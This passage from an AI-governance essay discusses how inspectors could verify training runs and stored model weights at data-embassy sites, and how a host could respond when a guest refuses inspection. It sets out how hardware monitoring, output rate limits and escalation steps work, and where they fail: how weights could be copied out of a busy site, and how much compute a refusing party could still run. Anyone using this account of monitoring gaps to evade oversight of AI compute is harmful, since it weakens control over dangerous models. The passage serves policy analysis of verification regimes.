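The larger disagreement is about checking what chips do. Baker and colleagues think a determined state could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Koopmanschap and Barten consider existing methods sufficient for any facility already under control, because inspectors who remain unsure can switch it off. Both may be right, but Koopmanschap and Barten deliberately leave out legal and sovereignty problems. The host of a data embassy may have given away the power to switch it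 off, so the quality of the measurements matters more there than in an ordinary data centre.

Secrecy is as much an obstacle to verification as technology. The guest has good reason to fear that a monitor on its network is a spying device. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides agree on one simple published design, take random units apart, and keep the monitors off the internet. To re-run samples, they propose a small "trusted cluster" in a room within a room. The inspectors supply and guard the computers, while the guest guards the outer room and controls everything that leaves it, which need only be a "pass" or "fail" result.

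However, a bare "fail" may not persuade anyone. Human auditors could follow up a strange result with new tests, but every answer they receive reveals a little more. According to Baker and colleagues, the Oxford Martin initiative's researchers have even suggested physically isolating auditors who volunteer for it. AI auditors might be easier to accept because the guest could wipe their memory afterwards, but both sides would then have to trust the auditor's software. Two less adversarial parties, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic, have tried confidential tests using hardware that keeps each side's data from the other.

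### Why weights are harder to verify than training

Stored weights leave almost none of the traces that a training run leaves. *The Closing Window* (2026) puts the weights of the leading open models at around 1 terabyte. Developers also make many copies during ordinary training, because different groups of chips each hold the weights.

An inspector can confirm that a declared model is present by computing a short fingerprint of the file and comparing it with the declaration, but no inspection can rule out another copy. Witnesses who watch the guest erase a drive know only that that drive is empty. *The Closing Window* calls verifiable deletion "an unsolved problem", and I see no reason to expect embassy sites to be an exception.

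*AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes hardware that would keep weights in enforced custody and might help verify promises about who can use them. Developers would have to build it in before training, and the paper acknowledges that custody is not a complete solution.

The guest could also agree to limit how fast data leaves the AI rooms, though this would work much better at a small site than a large one. One rack that produces 90,000 tokens a second needs to send out only about 360 kilobytes of text a second. At that rate, copying a 2-terabyte model would take 64 days, long enough for someone to notice. But if all 190 racks were serving users, the limit would have to be 190 times higher, and copying the same model would take about eight hours.

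Once a dangerous model exists, overseers do better to watch the chips that could run it. *The Closing Window* recommends monitoring all of the developer's inference as a minimum, along with surveillance to detect weights leaving. This is much harder than checking a training run, because the monitoring has no natural end and a few racks are enough to run the model. That difficulty is a strong reason to catch dangerous models while they are still being trained.

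### When the guest refuses

Suppose the meter shows the 25 MW hall drawing nearly full power, day and night, for 12 days. Software for ministries should use less power at night. If the hall has been training a model, it may already have done 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Inspectors ask to enter, as the agreement allows, and the guest refuses.

The refusal needs a price of its own. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) gives the standard condition for deterrence, in which a rational party cheats only if

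chance of being caught × penalty < chance of escaping × gain.

If the chance of being caught is one in four, the penalty has to be at least three times the gain to deter cheating. If a guest can refuse inspections without consequence, it can choose to be caught only when outsiders detect a violation, and the chance of that may be too low for any realistic penalty to deter it.

Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement should treat refusal as a breach in itself and presume that it hides another violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation. They also list responses in order of severity, from requests for clarification to temporary pauses and partial penalties. The steps below adapt that approach to this hall. The last column gives the most computing the hall could do after the refusal if its power stayed on.

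| Day | Step | Action | Possible compute since refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | Questions | Ask what is running and for whom; offer a video inspection or different inspectors | 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 3 | Presumption of breach | Record the refusal as a breach and treat the work as undeclared training until the guest shows otherwise | 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 4 | Halt to chips and service | Suppliers stop deliveries, spare parts and support; the host cuts power to the AI rooms if the agreement allows | 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
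| 14 | Market exclusion | Cooperating states bar the operator's new models until an inspection takes place | 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 30 | Termination | The host gives 30 days' notice that protection for AI computing will end | 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and 7.2 × 10²⁵ by day 60 |

Spending two days on questions does little harm, and there may be an innocent explanation. A tax ministry might be processing a year of returns overnight, and could show the job list by video without letting anyone in. The guest may also object to just one inspector, which is easy to fix by sending someone else.

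The presumption on day 3 should have limited effects. It justifies withdrawing privileges that depended on inspection, but it does not prove that the guest has trained a dangerous model. A host that announced such a finding would be embarrassed if the site did turn out to hold tax returns. The guest can end the presumption at any time by admitting inspectors.

Halting chip supplies and service would have little immediate effect on a cluster that is already installed. Mujtaba reports in *NVIDIA’s Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location To Tackle Trafficking* that NVIDIA says its tracking software has no "kill switch", so the supplier could not use it to turn off the chips. A study cited by Avellar and Grunewald found that a fleet of 1,056 older NVIDIA chips needed replacements at a rate of about 0.45% a year. At that rate, a hall with nearly 14,000 chips and no spare parts would lose about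 60 in a year. Newer chips may fail more often, but not often enough to stop a run that ends next month. The halt could hold back the guest's next cluster, but only the power cut would stop the current one, provided that the AI rooms have their own supply.

The threat of market exclusion would lead an American cloud company with contracts across Europe to press the guest to let the inspectors in, probably well before day 14, but it would have little effect on a national laboratory. Other governments also have to agree to the exclusion in advance, because few will write new rules in two weeks for someone else's dispute.

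If the power stays on, the hall could reach a total of 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP by day 60, including the 12 days before the refusal. That is just short of California's threshold. The host can lower this total by sending the termination notice on day 4 and promising to withdraw it after a satisfactory inspection. Protection would then end on day 34, when the total would be about 5.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The notice itself shuts nothing down, and waiting until day 30 to send it would give the run another 26 days, though some diplomats will think sending it on day 4 is too aggressive. If the agreement required 24 months' notice, as Estonia's does, the hall could do a further 8.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP before protection ended, more than Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4.

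Suppose instead that the guest agrees to admit the inspectors on day 5, after the host has cut the power. The inspectors would collect the sealed logs, count the racks, and re-run samples from the days before the cut. If they found only tax returns, the host would restore the power and withdraw its notice, and the guest would bear the cost of the lost days because it could have admitted the inspectors on Monday. If they found an undeclared model, they could seal the copies in the hall and ask where the others were. They could not check the answer, so the host would also need to tell other governments which model to look for and how many chips it takes to run.
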